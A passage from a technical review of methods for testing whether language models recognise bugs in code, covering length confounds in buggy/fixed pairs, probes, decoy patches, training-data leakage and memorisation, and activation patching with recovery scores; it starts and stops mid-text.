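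That last figure needs care because the matched pairs have only similar lengths, not necessarily equal ones. The vulnerable version is longer in only 125 of the full 1,000 pairs, so the patched version must be longer in at least 439 of the 564 matched pairs. The length rule would therefore be right on at least 78% of the matched pairs, as often as the median probe. A probe that reads averaged activations probably can't detect a difference of a few tokens that reliably. But a 400-token function can gain a 15-token check and still count as length-matched, and the probe may well detect the check.

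The 125 pairs in which the patch shortened the function provide a better test, because a probe that recognised vulnerable code should work on them too. The median probe ranked only 55% of them correctly (41 to 64% across models), and word frequencies gave 45%. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probe depends on code that patches add. With 125 pairs, however, chance can move a score by about nine points either way, so the test could have missed a weak signal. The probes were also trained mostly on patches that add code.

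A more direct test for the added check found little evidence of it. Cichoń and Dmitruk used activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, and asked whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check. The probability of "yes" was only 0.004 to 0.051 higher for the patched version. The oracles also ranked pairs no better than chance when asked about vulnerability, so they may not be sensitive enough to show what the probe detects.

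The researchers trained the probes on all pairs, not just the length-matched ones, so the probes could learn from large differences in length. They did not train probes on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the signal comes straight from the text. They also did not change activations along the probe's direction to see whether the answers changed. The 78% result is evidence that the activations contain something that separates the two versions, but not that the models use it. The models' own verdicts on these pairs were at or near chance.

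### Controls and their limits

Trivial baselines take little effort to run, so a study of pairs can report how the length rule and a word-frequency classifier perform on the same pairs it uses for the model. If the model does no better, its accuracy is poor evidence that it recognises faults. A model that does better, as GPT-5.5 did, must use some other information, but it may still rely on the surface cue for most pairs and a different cue for the rest. Each baseline also covers only the cue it measures. If every fix in a dataset replaced `>` with `>=`, the length rule would not help because the number of tokens stays the same, but a word-frequency classifier would detect the swap.

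Testing only on pairs without the cue addresses the question more directly, but few such pairs remain. It also changes the mix of repairs, because a fix that doesn't lengthen the code is more likely to swap an operator than to add a missing check. A model might therefore fail on these pairs because the faults are unfamiliar. In the Java study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini succeeded, so it is at least possible to tell the pairs apart.

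Researchers can also remove the difference in length by padding the shorter version. Bian and colleagues did this for 133 PrimeVul pairs by inserting text into the vulnerable version where the fix would go. Before padding, CodeBERT rated the vulnerable version higher in 12% of the pairs. Equalizing the lengths with comments taken from other functions raised the share to 83%. Putting the same comments into both versions raised it only to 20%, so adding comments to both does not produce the increase to 83%.

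But the share depended heavily on the filler. With lengths still equal, it was 71% with unused variables, 51% with comments written by a language model and 28% with comments made only of hyphens. These figures would be close together if padding changed only length. Each filler evidently affects CodeBERT differently, so the 83% does not measure how well it recognises faults when length is controlled for.

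Bian and colleagues also tried to control for length inside the detector by giving it length as a separate input and then setting that input to the same values for every function. With the same trained weights, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 39.4% to 59.4%. Length still affected the ratings through the code itself, since three of the four fillers raised the rating of the vulnerable version in most pairs.

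Padding with comments does not imitate an added check. For that, the buggy version needs a check that repairs nothing. In `slice_size`, the division crashes when `num_splits` is zero. Suppose the repair treats zero as a request not to split. A harmless check for one can then stand in the same place:

```diff
 int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
-    if (num_splits == 1) return input_size;
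+    if (num_splits == 0) return input_size;
     return input_size / num_splits;
 }
```

Dividing by one returns `input_size` anyway, so the version with the minus sign behaves exactly like the original buggy function. Call it the decoy. It has the same length and form as the fixed version and differs from it in one digit. For any measurement $s$,

$$s(\text{buggy})-s(\text{fixed})=\big(s(\text{buggy})-s(\text{decoy})\big)+\big(s(\text{decoy})-s(\text{fixed})\big).$$

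The first bracket is the effect of adding a check that repairs nothing, and the second is the effect of making that check repair the fault. If nearly all of the difference falls in the first bracket, the model is responding to code that looks like a repair. Bian and colleagues did not test fix-like changes that leave the vulnerability in place, which they acknowledge as a gap in their evidence. A model might also respond to the oddness of a decoy, since a programmer would have little reason to write a check that repairs nothing. Each decoy also needs a test run to confirm that the fault is still there.

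When a repair deletes code, the repaired version is usually the shorter one, which reverses the length cue. If a study averages accuracy on lengthening and shortening repairs with equal weight, the length rule scores $(100\%+0\%)/2=50\%$, however rare deletions are. The average is imprecise when there are few deletions. The Java data has 16 shortening repairs, so a single pair changes the accuracy for that group by about six percentage points. A repair can also shorten a function overall and still add a check, for instance when the developer simplifies something else in the same commit.

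Generated pairs can supply the missing cases, in which the buggy version is longer than the fixed one. The function `total` skipped the first price because its loop started at 1. A researcher can take the repaired function and produce the same wrong results by inserting `prices = prices[1:]` before the loop. The fix is then to delete that line. A probe that treats added code as a sign of the fix would mistake the buggy version for the fixed one.

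## Leakage from training data, shared projects and shared origins

A model's response to a pair can also depend on text outside the pair. One or both versions may have been in the model's pretraining data, the large body of text and code it was first trained on. The pairs used to fit a probe may come from the same project as the test pairs, or even from the same bug. Generated pairs may be derived from the test pairs. Any of these leaks can produce a good result even if the model has no general ability to recognise faults.

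### Fixes in the training data

Most bug benchmarks come from popular open-source projects, and so does much of the code that language models train on. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, a very large public collection of training code, for the patches of six benchmarks. They found 62 to 79% of each benchmark's patches, including 72% of those in Defects4J.

Such collections usually include the latest state of each project but not its history. If a developer fixed a bug in 2015, a collection made from 2023 snapshots contains the fixed version, but not the buggy one unless someone copied it elsewhere.

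Older models clearly reproduced such fixes. Of the correct patches that GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-7b wrote for Defects4J, 79% and 87%, respectively, were identical to the developers' patches. An exact match proves little when a bug has only one sensible repair, so researchers also altered the buggy code so that the models should no longer produce the original repair. The two models still produced it for 82% and 88% of the bugs.

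De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, made gentler changes and tested seven later models. They renamed variables and rewrote loops and conditions without changing what the code does, and asked for each repair ten times before these changes and ten times after. On Defects4J, the average success rate fell by 4 points for GPT-4o, 5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16 for Llama 3.1 8B.

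Part of this drop comes from how they chose the bugs. They counted only bugs that the model had repaired at least once in the original form, which favours lucky runs. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of repairing a certain kind of bug, altered or not. Among the bugs it happens to repair at least once in ten attempts, the expected success rate before the change is

$$\frac{0.06}{1-0.94^{10}}\approx 13\%,$$

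and afterwards it is 6%. The rates for StarCoder2, the weakest of the seven, were 13.9% and 6.1%, so luck could account for nearly its whole drop. This effect can add at most ten points, however, so it doesn't explain all of Llama's 16.

On GitBug-Java, a set of newer bugs, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did no worse after the changes. They could still have memorised these bugs, which date from January to October 2023, since De Koning and colleagues put the models' training cutoffs in October and November of that year. The comparison also used only 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o.

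The pattern of the drops is better evidence for memorisation. Among the files that were easiest for the four open models to predict, the more predictable ones tended to have larger drops, though the correlations were modest (0.17 to 0.40). For Gemma 2, many of the affected bugs came from two projects, Lang and Math. *ASAD* (2026) cites measurements in which Defects4J was about as hard for Llama 3 and Mistral models to predict as unseen code. The two findings are compatible if memorisation is concentrated in a few projects, because an average over the benchmark would hide it. *ASAD* also argues that a model which had memorised the fixes would repair nearly every bug, whereas its best rate was 32.5%, but this rules out only complete memorisation.

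### What current models reproduce

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave current models the first 40% of changed blocks from developers' patches to 140 Python projects and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 19.2% of the blocks almost word for word and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.1%, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 1.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights are public.

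Yet little of the memorised text appeared in the models' solutions. Opus 5.5 completed 27 blocks exactly, but when it implemented the same changes from a description, its solutions contained on average only 20% of the lines in those blocks. The models also did not do measurably better on projects whose code they could reproduce, though the uncertainty is large. For Opus 5.5, the difference could be anything from 18 points worse to 8 points better.

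Other recent results also suggest that memorisation has little effect on scores. *DDBench* (2026) compared 204 successful repairs by coding agents with the developers' fixes and found that 44 shared no lines with them. Success did not depend on how recent the bug was. Rahman (2026), in *From Observation to Explanation*, reports that seven models wrote Python classes equally well whether the original code was older or newer than their training cutoffs. Rahman's conclusion that this rules out memorisation is too strong, because a test on 400 classes could miss a small advantage.

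Wu and colleagues found an effect of leakage on two public leaderboards for bug fixing, but it shrank over time. When they removed the bugs whose fixes had probably been in the training data, success rates fell by a relative 40% for 2023 and 5% for 2025. These drops may overstate the effect of memorisation, because fixes that survive unchanged in a project for years may also be easier.

This evidence is more reassuring for repair scores than for studies of activations. An agent repairing a bug writes new text, whereas a model in a patching experiment processes the published text itself, which is much closer to Cuadron and Gupta's completion test. The model's activations could reflect a memorised function even if its repairs show no sign of memorisation.

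### What memorisation does to a causal test

Suppose `can_pay` appeared in thousands of projects, always with `>=`. A researcher gives a model the version with `>` and asks whether it is correct. The model outputs "no". The researcher then replaces the activation at the operator with the one from the fixed version, and the output shifts towards "yes".

The experiment has found a place in the model that affects the answer. But the activation there may indicate only that the text continues as expected, not what happens when the two amounts are equal. In this pair the familiar version is also the correct one, so recall and a representation of the fault would produce the same shift.

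They predict different shifts when the buggy version is the familiar one. This happens when a bug goes unnoticed for years, other projects copy the code, and nobody updates the copies after the original is fixed. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 17% of the file versions in The Stack v2 are copies of code that has a newer version elsewhere. About 17% of those newer versions are bug fixes.

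Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched the same collection for both sides of 16,899 single-statement Java repairs. They then measured which version was more probable according to StarCoder2-7B, a model trained on The Stack v2, in two ways:

| Found in the training data | Share of pairs | Fix preferred, by average token probability | Fix preferred, by least probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version only | 14% | 62% | 68% |
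| Neither | 67% | 57% | 76% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| Buggy version only | 7% | 44% | 78% |

By the geometric mean of token probabilities, a model usually prefers the fix when only the fix was in its training data, and the bug when only the bug was. By the least probable token, it prefers the fix in all four groups. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that this second measure captures something about correctness itself. That seems doubtful, because when the models completed the code, they wrote the buggy line more often than the fixed one in every group.

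Exposure alone may not explain the 18-point gap between the first and last rows. Bugs in the last group had survived for 14,152 commits on average, compared with 6,169 over the whole dataset. A bug that programmers overlook for so long may also get a higher probability from a model that was never trained on it.

The same grouping can be used for patching. Let $\phi$ be the part of a patch's effect that is due to the fault and $\mu$ the part due to familiarity, both measured towards the answer "correct". When the activation comes from the fixed version, the expected effects are

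$$E_{\text{fixed seen}}=\phi+\mu,\qquad E_{\text{buggy seen}}=\phi-\mu.$$

Half the sum gives $\phi$ and half the difference gives $\mu$. If the effect changes sign between the groups, familiarity outweighs the fault. The calculation assumes that the faults in the two groups are comparable and that familiarity matters equally in both, so the researcher should match the groups on the kind of bug and the size of the repair.

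### Shared bugs, projects and ancestors

Shared projects and shared origins can cause leakage even if the model has never seen the code, because these leaks arise when a researcher fits a probe, a correctness direction or a classifier. Eight of the bugs behind Eslamloo and Roy's real Java pairs supplied more than one pair, so a random split could put one method from a bug in the training set and another from the same bug in the test set.

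Pairs from one project also tend to share helper functions and ways of fixing bugs. If a project's developers always fix null errors by calling their own `requireValue` function, a probe can learn that name and do well on other pairs from that project. It would then fail on other projects, as Chiu's classifier did when applied to QEMU instead of FFmpeg.

Removing duplicates catches only the most obvious leakage. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), an early study of language models' code completions, dropped pairs that had the same preceding code, bug and fix as another pair, but this would have kept two functions that differ in one variable name.

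Leakage through generated pairs is harder to detect, as Eslamloo and Roy showed with pairs they generated from real examples. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the generated methods, then tested whether it could classify individual methods from the real pairs as buggy or fixed. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen buggy method gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fixed one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

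When the training data included descendants of the bugs in the test set, the area was 0.83. Without those descendants, the same classifier reached 0.57, and seven classifiers of different types ranged from 0.55 to 0.61. The area was still 0.81 after the researchers cut the overlapping set to 2,720 pairs, so the larger amount of training data doesn't explain the gap. A random forest trained on the real pairs, with each bug kept on one side of the split, reached only about 0.64.

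No generated method was a copy of a real one. Eslamloo and Roy measured the similarity of two methods by dividing the number of distinct sequences of five consecutive tokens they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The highest similarity between a generated method and a real one was 0.448, so a filter for near-copies would probably have removed nothing.

The classifier must have picked up something less direct. Each generated pair is similar to its example in length and in the kind of fix. If a real 180-token method lacks a null check and the fix adds one, the pairs generated from it will be about as long, with the check missing from the buggy version and present in the fixed one. A classifier can learn that combination and apply it to the original pair without learning anything that helps with other bugs. The individual predictions from the overlapping run no longer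 exist, so nobody can recompute the 0.83, and the comparison covers only one type of classifier. Still, the gap is large enough that any study with generated pairs should control for this overlap.

### A procedure for limiting leakage

For each pair, researchers should first record the project, the bug, the fixing commit and the dates on which the faulty code was written and repaired. For a generated pair, they should also list every real example in its prompt, ideally identified by bug. Eslamloo and Roy can no longer tell which of two methods from the same bug served as the example for 38 generated pairs, but this doesn't affect their split because they exclude all descendants of a bug together. These records don't capture what the generating model memorised in training. A model that had memorised Defects4J could write a pair resembling one of its bugs even if the prompt contained a different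 one.

The next step is to split the data by bug. The researcher puts all real pairs from a bug in the same part, then removes from the training data every generated pair with an ancestor in the test part. A pair based on bugs A and B is removed if either bug is in the test part. In Eslamloo and Roy's main experiment, this left between 2,609 and 3,355 of the 4,275 generated pairs for training. They did not split by project as well, so a probe trained this way could still benefit from a project's habits. Splitting by project prevents this, but it leaves few independent groups, since Defects4J covers only 17 projects. It also doesn't account for code that one project copied from another.

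Researchers can guard against leakage from pretraining by using commits made after the model's training cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists the stated cutoffs as June 2024 for gpt-oss, August 2024 for Gemma 3 and June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. Activation patching requires a model's weights, which are available for gpt-oss and Gemma 3, so researchers using it on these models have more than two years of later commits to choose from. Studies of Anthropic's models have only a few months of later commits, even if they examine only the models' answers.

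A model's cutoff date may be unstated or differ between stages of training. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot don't state one in the sources that *Beyond Passing Tests* examined. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ends in September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026. Newer models may also have trained on tasks that were unseen by earlier ones. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) treats tasks from after June 2024 as unseen, yet one of the models it tests, GPT-5.4, has a cutoff of August 2025.

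New projects can contain old code, too. Wu and colleagues tested a method for detecting whether a project had been in a model's training data, using projects created after its training cutoff as negative examples. The method sometimes wrongly flagged these projects, and 90% of those errors came from code reused from older projects.

A more serious problem for pairs is that a recent fix can repair an old bug. The training data may then include the buggy version but not the fixed one, which replaces one imbalance with its opposite. All the bugs in *PROBE*, for example, were in the code at the start of 2025, and maintainers fixed them later. Paina and colleagues list a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its training data could include every buggy version and hardly any of the fixes. The training data for Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026, could include most of the fixes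 as well.

Both the bug and its fix should therefore date from after the cutoff. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line, and *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* used it to find when a bug was introduced. This rule leaves only bugs that developers fixed fairly quickly, which may be the easier ones to notice.

A difference between older and newer code can have causes other than memorisation. *RoboDx* (2026) measured the share of distinctive lines in a developer's fix that reappear word for word in a model's successful repair. For every model, the share was lower for fixes merged before 2026 than for those merged in 2026, whereas memorisation would be expected to make it higher for the older fixes. However, the size of the fixes confounds the comparison, and the study did not record the models' training cutoffs.

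For pairs that a model may have seen, renaming and restructuring can make the text less familiar. The researcher must apply the same changes to both versions. For `can_pay`, the result might be:

```diff
 def is_affordable(funds, cost):
-    return cost < funds
+    return cost <= funds
```

The new names and the reversed comparison don't change the function's behaviour. The original test can confirm this once it calls the function by its new name. But a model may still recognise a longer function from its structure, as GPT-3.5 apparently did after much heavier changes. A weaker result on the altered pairs also doesn't prove memorisation. De Koning and colleagues found that three of their four open models also had a larger drop in performance on the least familiar code, where there should be little to recall.

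Finally, researchers can compare how predictable the two versions are to the model. For a text of $n$ tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and a lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable. If the effect of a patch is large only in pairs where $L(\text{buggy})-L(\text{fixed})$ is large, familiarity may explain it. Correct code can be more predictable without having been in the training data, however, so adjusting for this difference could also remove part of the effect under study.

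Likelihoods are also poor evidence of what a model was trained on. Wu and colleagues tested four likelihood-based detection methods on models whose training data is known, and the methods did about as well as guessing. In one example, the fix is the kind of small edit that minimal pairs consist of. It replaces the value `1` with the variable `right`, and the scores before and after are almost the same.

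Researchers can search public training data, such as that of StarCoder2 and Olmo 3, directly for both the buggy and fixed versions, but the results can be wrong. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched for matching stretches of 50 characters and added surrounding code to each query because most single statements are short. A match may therefore include part of the statement but miss the one character that the fix changed.

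## Activation patching on code pairs

Activation patching has a stricter requirement for pairs than training a probe does, because each activation copied from one run must be inserted at the same piece of code in the other. Handwritten pairs can meet this requirement, but few repairs from real repositories do.

### Three runs and a recovery score

Suppose a prompt contains one version of `can_pay`, followed by the beginning of a test:

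```python
assert can_pay(5, 5) ==
```

The fixed version returns `True` for these amounts and the buggy version returns `False`. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The margin is the logit for `True` minus the logit for `False`, and it is positive if the model gives `True` a higher probability than `False`.

The researcher runs the model on both versions and stores the activations. Here the fixed version provides the source run and the buggy version the destination run. The researcher then repeats the destination run many times, each time replacing one activation with the matching one from the source run:

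```python
source = run(fixed_prompt)
dest = run(buggy_prompt)

for layer in layers:
    for pos in positions:
        patched = run(buggy_prompt,
                      replace=(layer, pos, source.activation[layer, pos]))
        recovery[layer, pos] = ((patched.margin - dest.margin)
                                / (source.margin - dest.margin))
```

The model recomputes everything that depends on the replaced activation. The two runs are identical up to the operator, so only the dozen or so positions from there onwards need patching. Patching each of them at each of 32 layers still takes nearly 400 runs for a very small function. Researchers often replace the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. For finer detail, they replace the output of a single attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between positions.

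The last line of the loop computes the recovery score,

$$r=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{destination}}}{m_{\text{source}}-m_{\text{destination}}},$$

where $m$ is the margin. Suppose the margin is $-1.5$ in the destination run, $2.5$ in the source run and $0.5$ after a patch. Then

$$r=\frac{0.5-(-1.5)}{2.5-(-1.5)}=\frac{2}{4}=0.5,$$

so the patch restores half of the difference between the runs. It also changes the model's answer, because the margin is now positive. With margins of $-3$ and $1$, the same score would leave the margin at $-1$ and the answer at `False`. A negative score means that the patch moved the margin away from the source run, and a score above 1 means that it overshot.

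The score becomes unreliable when the two runs hardly differ. If a model fails to detect the bug, its margin might be 2.00 for the buggy version and 2.05 for the fixed one. A patch that raises the margin to 2.04 scores 0.8 for a change of only 0.04, and one that raises it to 2.20 scores 4. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore required the two margins to differ by at least 0.1 logits, and checked their results with limits of 0.05 and 0.25. Even 0.1 is lenient, since at that gap a patch that moves the margin by only 0.03 scores 0.3.

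Averaging scores across pairs makes the problem worse. Suppose one pair has a gap of 4 and a score of 0.5, and another has a gap of 0.05 and a score of 4. The average score is 2.25, but the patches restored only 2.2 of the 4.05 logits that separate the runs, or 54%. Dividing the total change by the total gap prevents a pair with a small gap from dominating the result.

Margins are also better than probabilities for this purpose. If a model already gives the right answer a probability near zero, a patch that further weakens its preference for that answer can barely reduce that probability. Zhang and Nanda tested both measures on GPT-2 small, using a task in which two attention heads are known to lower the right answer's logit. When they swapped one plausible name for another in the prompt, patching detected both heads if they measured its effect by logit difference, but only one if they used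 probability.

Researchers could add random noise to the important tokens instead of building pairs, but this choice affects the result. When Zhang and Nanda used noise to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. With plausible replacement words, the peak was far weaker. When the task was completing Python docstrings, noise could make the results very erratic. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. A second version of a function is ordinary text, which is a good reason to make the effort to find one.

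### What each direction tests

Copying from the fixed run into the buggy run tests whether one activation is enough to bring back the fixed version's answer. Copying the other way tests whether that answer survives when the activation is replaced. The two tests can disagree if the model stores the same information in more than one place. Suppose positions A and B both register which operator the function uses:

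| How the model uses A and B | Copy A from fixed to buggy | Copy A from buggy to fixed |
|---|---|---|
| `True` if either indicates `>=` | Answer changes to `True` | Answer stays `True` |
| `True` only if both indicate `>=` | Answer stays `False` | Answer changes to `False` |

Patching in only one direction would miss A in one of these cases. Patching in both directions finds A in each case, though it still doesn't reveal every interaction between places.

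Some high scores follow from the method itself. If two versions differ in one token, replacing the residual stream at that token before the first layer is the same as replacing the token, so the score is 1. After the last layer, the state at the last position alone determines the next token, so replacing it also gives a score of 1. Replacing the residual stream at every position from the edit onwards would reproduce the source run. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives this as the reason for patching the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

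The interesting results lie between these two ends. They show which tokens carry the difference after it leaves the operator, and at which layer it reaches the last position.

### Conflicts between text and code

Few researchers have applied patching to code. A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together perform a task, and Rahman calls circuit-level analysis of code models "virtually absent" from software engineering research. In a pilot study, Rahman examined how two small code models choose between alternative names for the same library. Replacing activations with those from another context changed the name the models predicted.

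The 45 sets of snippets by Abdelsalam and colleagues allow a much more detailed experiment. Each set has three short Python functions. In one, the code does what its comment or name suggests. Another has a changed cue, for example "odd" instead of "even", and the third has the original cue but changed code, for example `1` instead of `0`. Four models predicted what the code would output:

| Model | Text and code agree | Cue changed | Code changed |
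|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

These shares of correct answers give the average drop of 39.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading cue implied, so the errors weren't simply random.

The researchers then patched the residual stream in both directions for every model and both kinds of conflict, which made 720 comparisons. For each comparison they recorded the best score at the changed text, at the last position, and at any token between them that reached at least 0.3:

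| Place | Layer of the best score (median) | Best score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed text | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| Last position | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

Qwen has 28 layers and the other models have 32. In one example from Qwen, the researchers copied activations from a run with the cue "odd" into a run with the cue "even". The score was high at the changed word in an early layer, then at a `0` in the code's test for even numbers, and finally at the last token.

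The scores near 1 at the two ends are close to what the method guarantees. The early peak is also weak evidence of when the model uses the changed text, because the score there starts near 1 and a slight overshoot at layer 2 is enough to create a maximum. Knowing the layer at which the score falls would be more useful.

The tokens in between are the main finding. Each comparison had 3.67 of them on average, but the median was one, so the difference often passed through very few places strongly enough to count. Their typical score of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because it excludes tokens below 0.3 and uses only the best layer for each remaining token. The analysis could also have missed many weak effects. Still, the pattern was similar with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5, and in both directions.

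### Why mined pairs do not line up

Abdelsalam and colleagues could choose changes that kept the number of tokens constant, but the repair of `slice_size` adds a line:

```diff
 int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
+    if (num_splits == 0) return input_size;
     return input_size / num_splits;
 }
```

If the tokenizer splits each name at the underscore, the new line has 11 tokens. The fourth token of the function body is `/` in the buggy version and `_splits` in the fixed one, so copying activations by position would pair tokens that don't correspond.

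Only 20 of Eslamloo and Roy's 170 real Java pairs have versions of equal length, and even versions of equal length may not have corresponding tokens at the same positions. For example, their generated `equalsIgnoreCase` repair swaps the variable and the constant. A researcher therefore has to check which token is at each position, using the tokenizer of the model under study.

The strictest remedy is to discard examples whose versions differ in token count. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which tested how language models use parts of drug names, compared each real name with three altered versions. The study kept a set only if its four names had the same number of tokens, its four full prompts did too, and the model's response differed enough to measure. This left 168 sets. On mined code, such a filter would mainly keep pairs that replace an operator, constant or variable. It would remove most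 pairs that add a check, which is among the most common repairs, so the results would not apply to added checks.

Matching by syntax keeps more pairs. A parser can identify the division in both versions of `slice_size`, and the researcher can copy its activation even though its position has moved by 11 tokens. But the new check's tokens have no counterpart in the buggy version, so this method can't patch the repair itself and can only detect its influence on later tokens. Those later tokens also follow a longer text in the fixed version, which may explain part of the difference in their activations.

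*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* used a rougher kind of matching for prompts about rewards at different times. The prompts had labelled sections, and the study mapped positions proportionally within each one. If a section runs from $a$ to $b$ in the source and from $a'$ to $b'$ in the destination, position $p$ maps to

$$p' = a' + (p-a)\,\frac{b'-a'}{b-a},$$

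rounded to a whole position. This makes sense when corresponding sections have the same structure. In `slice_size`, the body has 8 tokens in the buggy version and 19 in the fixed one, counting the closing brace. The division sign is token 15 of the longer body, so it maps to $1+14\times 7/18\approx 6.4$. Token 6 of the shorter body is `_splits`, so the activation still ends up in the wrong place.

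*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) instead inserted padding tokens into each segment of the shorter prompt until the segments were equally long. The paper acknowledges that padding can change the model's answer, and it discarded samples whose logit difference exceeded 5 in either direction after alignment. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes the same point formally. Padding gives two texts the same length by definition, but it leaves the model's behaviour nearly unchanged only under further conditions, for example if the model's attention ignores the padding. Using comments as padding in code carries the same risk, since CodeBERT's rankings in the padding test by Bian and colleagues depended heavily on the filler.

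The decoy version of `slice_size` adds a check that repairs nothing. It solves the alignment problem more cleanly because every token lines up with the fixed version. Patching between these two versions can locate the effect of making the check work, but not the effect of having a check at all, which may be what the model responds to in the original pair.

The simplest option is to patch activations only at the tokens that follow the function. If both prompts end with the same question, its tokens line up when counted from the end, however much code the repair added. This makes nearly every mined pair usable. The scores show at which layers the difference between the functions reaches the question, but not which part of the function it came from.

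### Combining pairs of different shapes

Even if the two members of each pair align, a researcher who wants one result for many pairs has to decide which positions to combine. Summing over all positions can hide effects, since a connection between two model parts that raises the margin at one position and lowers it equally at another has a total of zero. A connection with small effects at every position can also outrank one with a single large effect.

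Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems in GPT-2 small. They ranked connections by importance with and without cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% differed between the rankings. When they kept the method and changed only the sample of prompts, 3.9% differed. They also compared ranking by the sum over positions with ranking by the largest single effect. The difference was 17.5% between the methods and 3.6% between samples of prompts.

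They solve this by labeling spans of text by role. For example, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, although one is longer. They add up the effects within each span, then average them across examples. A language model can devise and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits reproduced the original model's answers about as well as circuits based on human labels. In one task, keeping positions separate gave equally faithful circuits with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

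For code, the spans might be the signature, the condition, the faulty statement and the return value. But the method requires every example to have the same spans in the same order. A function with an added check has a span that its buggy version lacks, and a repair that wraps a statement in a condition has a different structure from one that returns early. The labels also solve only the problem of averaging, so to calculate an effect within one pair, the researcher still needs a matching activation from the other version, or an average in its place.

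*InversionView* (2024) describes a difficulty with tasks in which the relevant positions vary between inputs. A single circuit can have every position feed into the same part of the model, but this reveals little about how that part works. Building a separate circuit for each input takes much more computation and leaves the researcher to work out what the circuits have in common. Mined bugs present this difficulty because the fault may be an incorrect loop bound in one function and a missing null check in another. Grouping the pairs by kind of repair before averaging seems the most practical response. The choice of inputs matters even when the computation stays the same, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods can recover different circuits when only the frequencies of the input tokens change.

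### Using a failing test as the readout

A commit with a good test already contains one of the two answers that patching compares. For `can_pay`, that answer is the `True` in `assert can_pay(5, 5) == True`. Running the same call on the buggy version gives the other answer, `False`. The researcher then deletes everything after `==` and places the unfinished line after each version of the function.

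The values returned by the correct and buggy versions must differ in their first token. For `total`, the function that skips the first price, the call `total([2, 10])` should return 12 but returns 10 in the buggy version. Some tokenizers split numbers into digits, so both answers begin with `1`. The researcher can add that `1` to the prompt and compare the next digit, or choose a list for which the first digits differ. A new list also avoids reusing the developer's test, which the model may have memorised. The researcher can find suitable inputs by running both versions on many values.

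Many faults don't produce a wrong value. All the buggy methods in Eslamloo and Roy's Java dataset throw an exception, and `slice_size(6, 0)` crashes. For these, the prompt can list the two outcomes, for example "returns normally" and "throws an exception", for the model to choose between, with the order swapped in half of the prompts.

For the test-based readout in the second part of their study, Abdelsalam and colleagues had the models write three assertions for each snippet, then cut each one off before the expected value. They excluded assertions for which both interpretations implied the same value. The conflicts lowered the share of correct assertions by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of conflict.

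The patching results were much like the earlier ones, with an additional stage. The best scores came at around layer 2 for the changed text, layers 8 to 10 for other tokens in the prompt, layers 11 to 13 for tokens in the unfinished test, and the final layer for the last position. On average, 1.64 tokens in the test passed the cutoff of 0.3. This is encouraging for mined pairs because the test's tokens are the same for both versions, so patching them should work even when a repair has shifted all the tokens inside the function.

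However, an assertion normally states what code should do, which may differ from what it does. If a model completes the test with `True` after reading the buggy `can_pay`, it may have misread the operator, or it may have read it correctly and concluded that a customer with exactly enough money should be able to pay. Asking what the call returns is a better test of whether the model can follow the code. The unfinished assertion is better for studying how the model weighs the code against its apparent purpose.

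### A bug can also be a conflict with its own name

A bug rarely changes the name of the function or the comments around it. The name of the buggy `can_pay` still describes the intended behaviour, as in the snippets where Abdelsalam and colleagues changed the code but left the cue alone. Accuracy on those snippets fell by 40 to 47 percentage points. A model that relies on the name may answer `True` for both versions, which leaves almost no gap for a patch to recover.

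If there is a gap, the patch may locate where the model compares the name with the code. In `can_pay`, that comparison is a reasonable way to recognise the fault, because only the name shows what the function is meant to do. In `slice_size`, the division by zero is dangerous whatever the function is called. Averaging the two kinds of bug together would mix conflicts between name and code with faults in the code itself.

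Replacing the names in both versions with neutral ones such as `f`, `a` and `b` removes most of the conflict, but also most of the information about what the function is for. Crossing names with operators keeps that information. A function called `has_more(balance, price)` should return `False` for equal amounts, so the correct operator is now `>`:

| Name | With `>=` | With `>` |
|---|---|---|
| `can_pay` | Correct | Faulty |
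| `has_more` | Faulty | Correct |

The researcher asks whether each function is correct and subtracts the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" to get a margin $c$. The effect of a match between name and operator is

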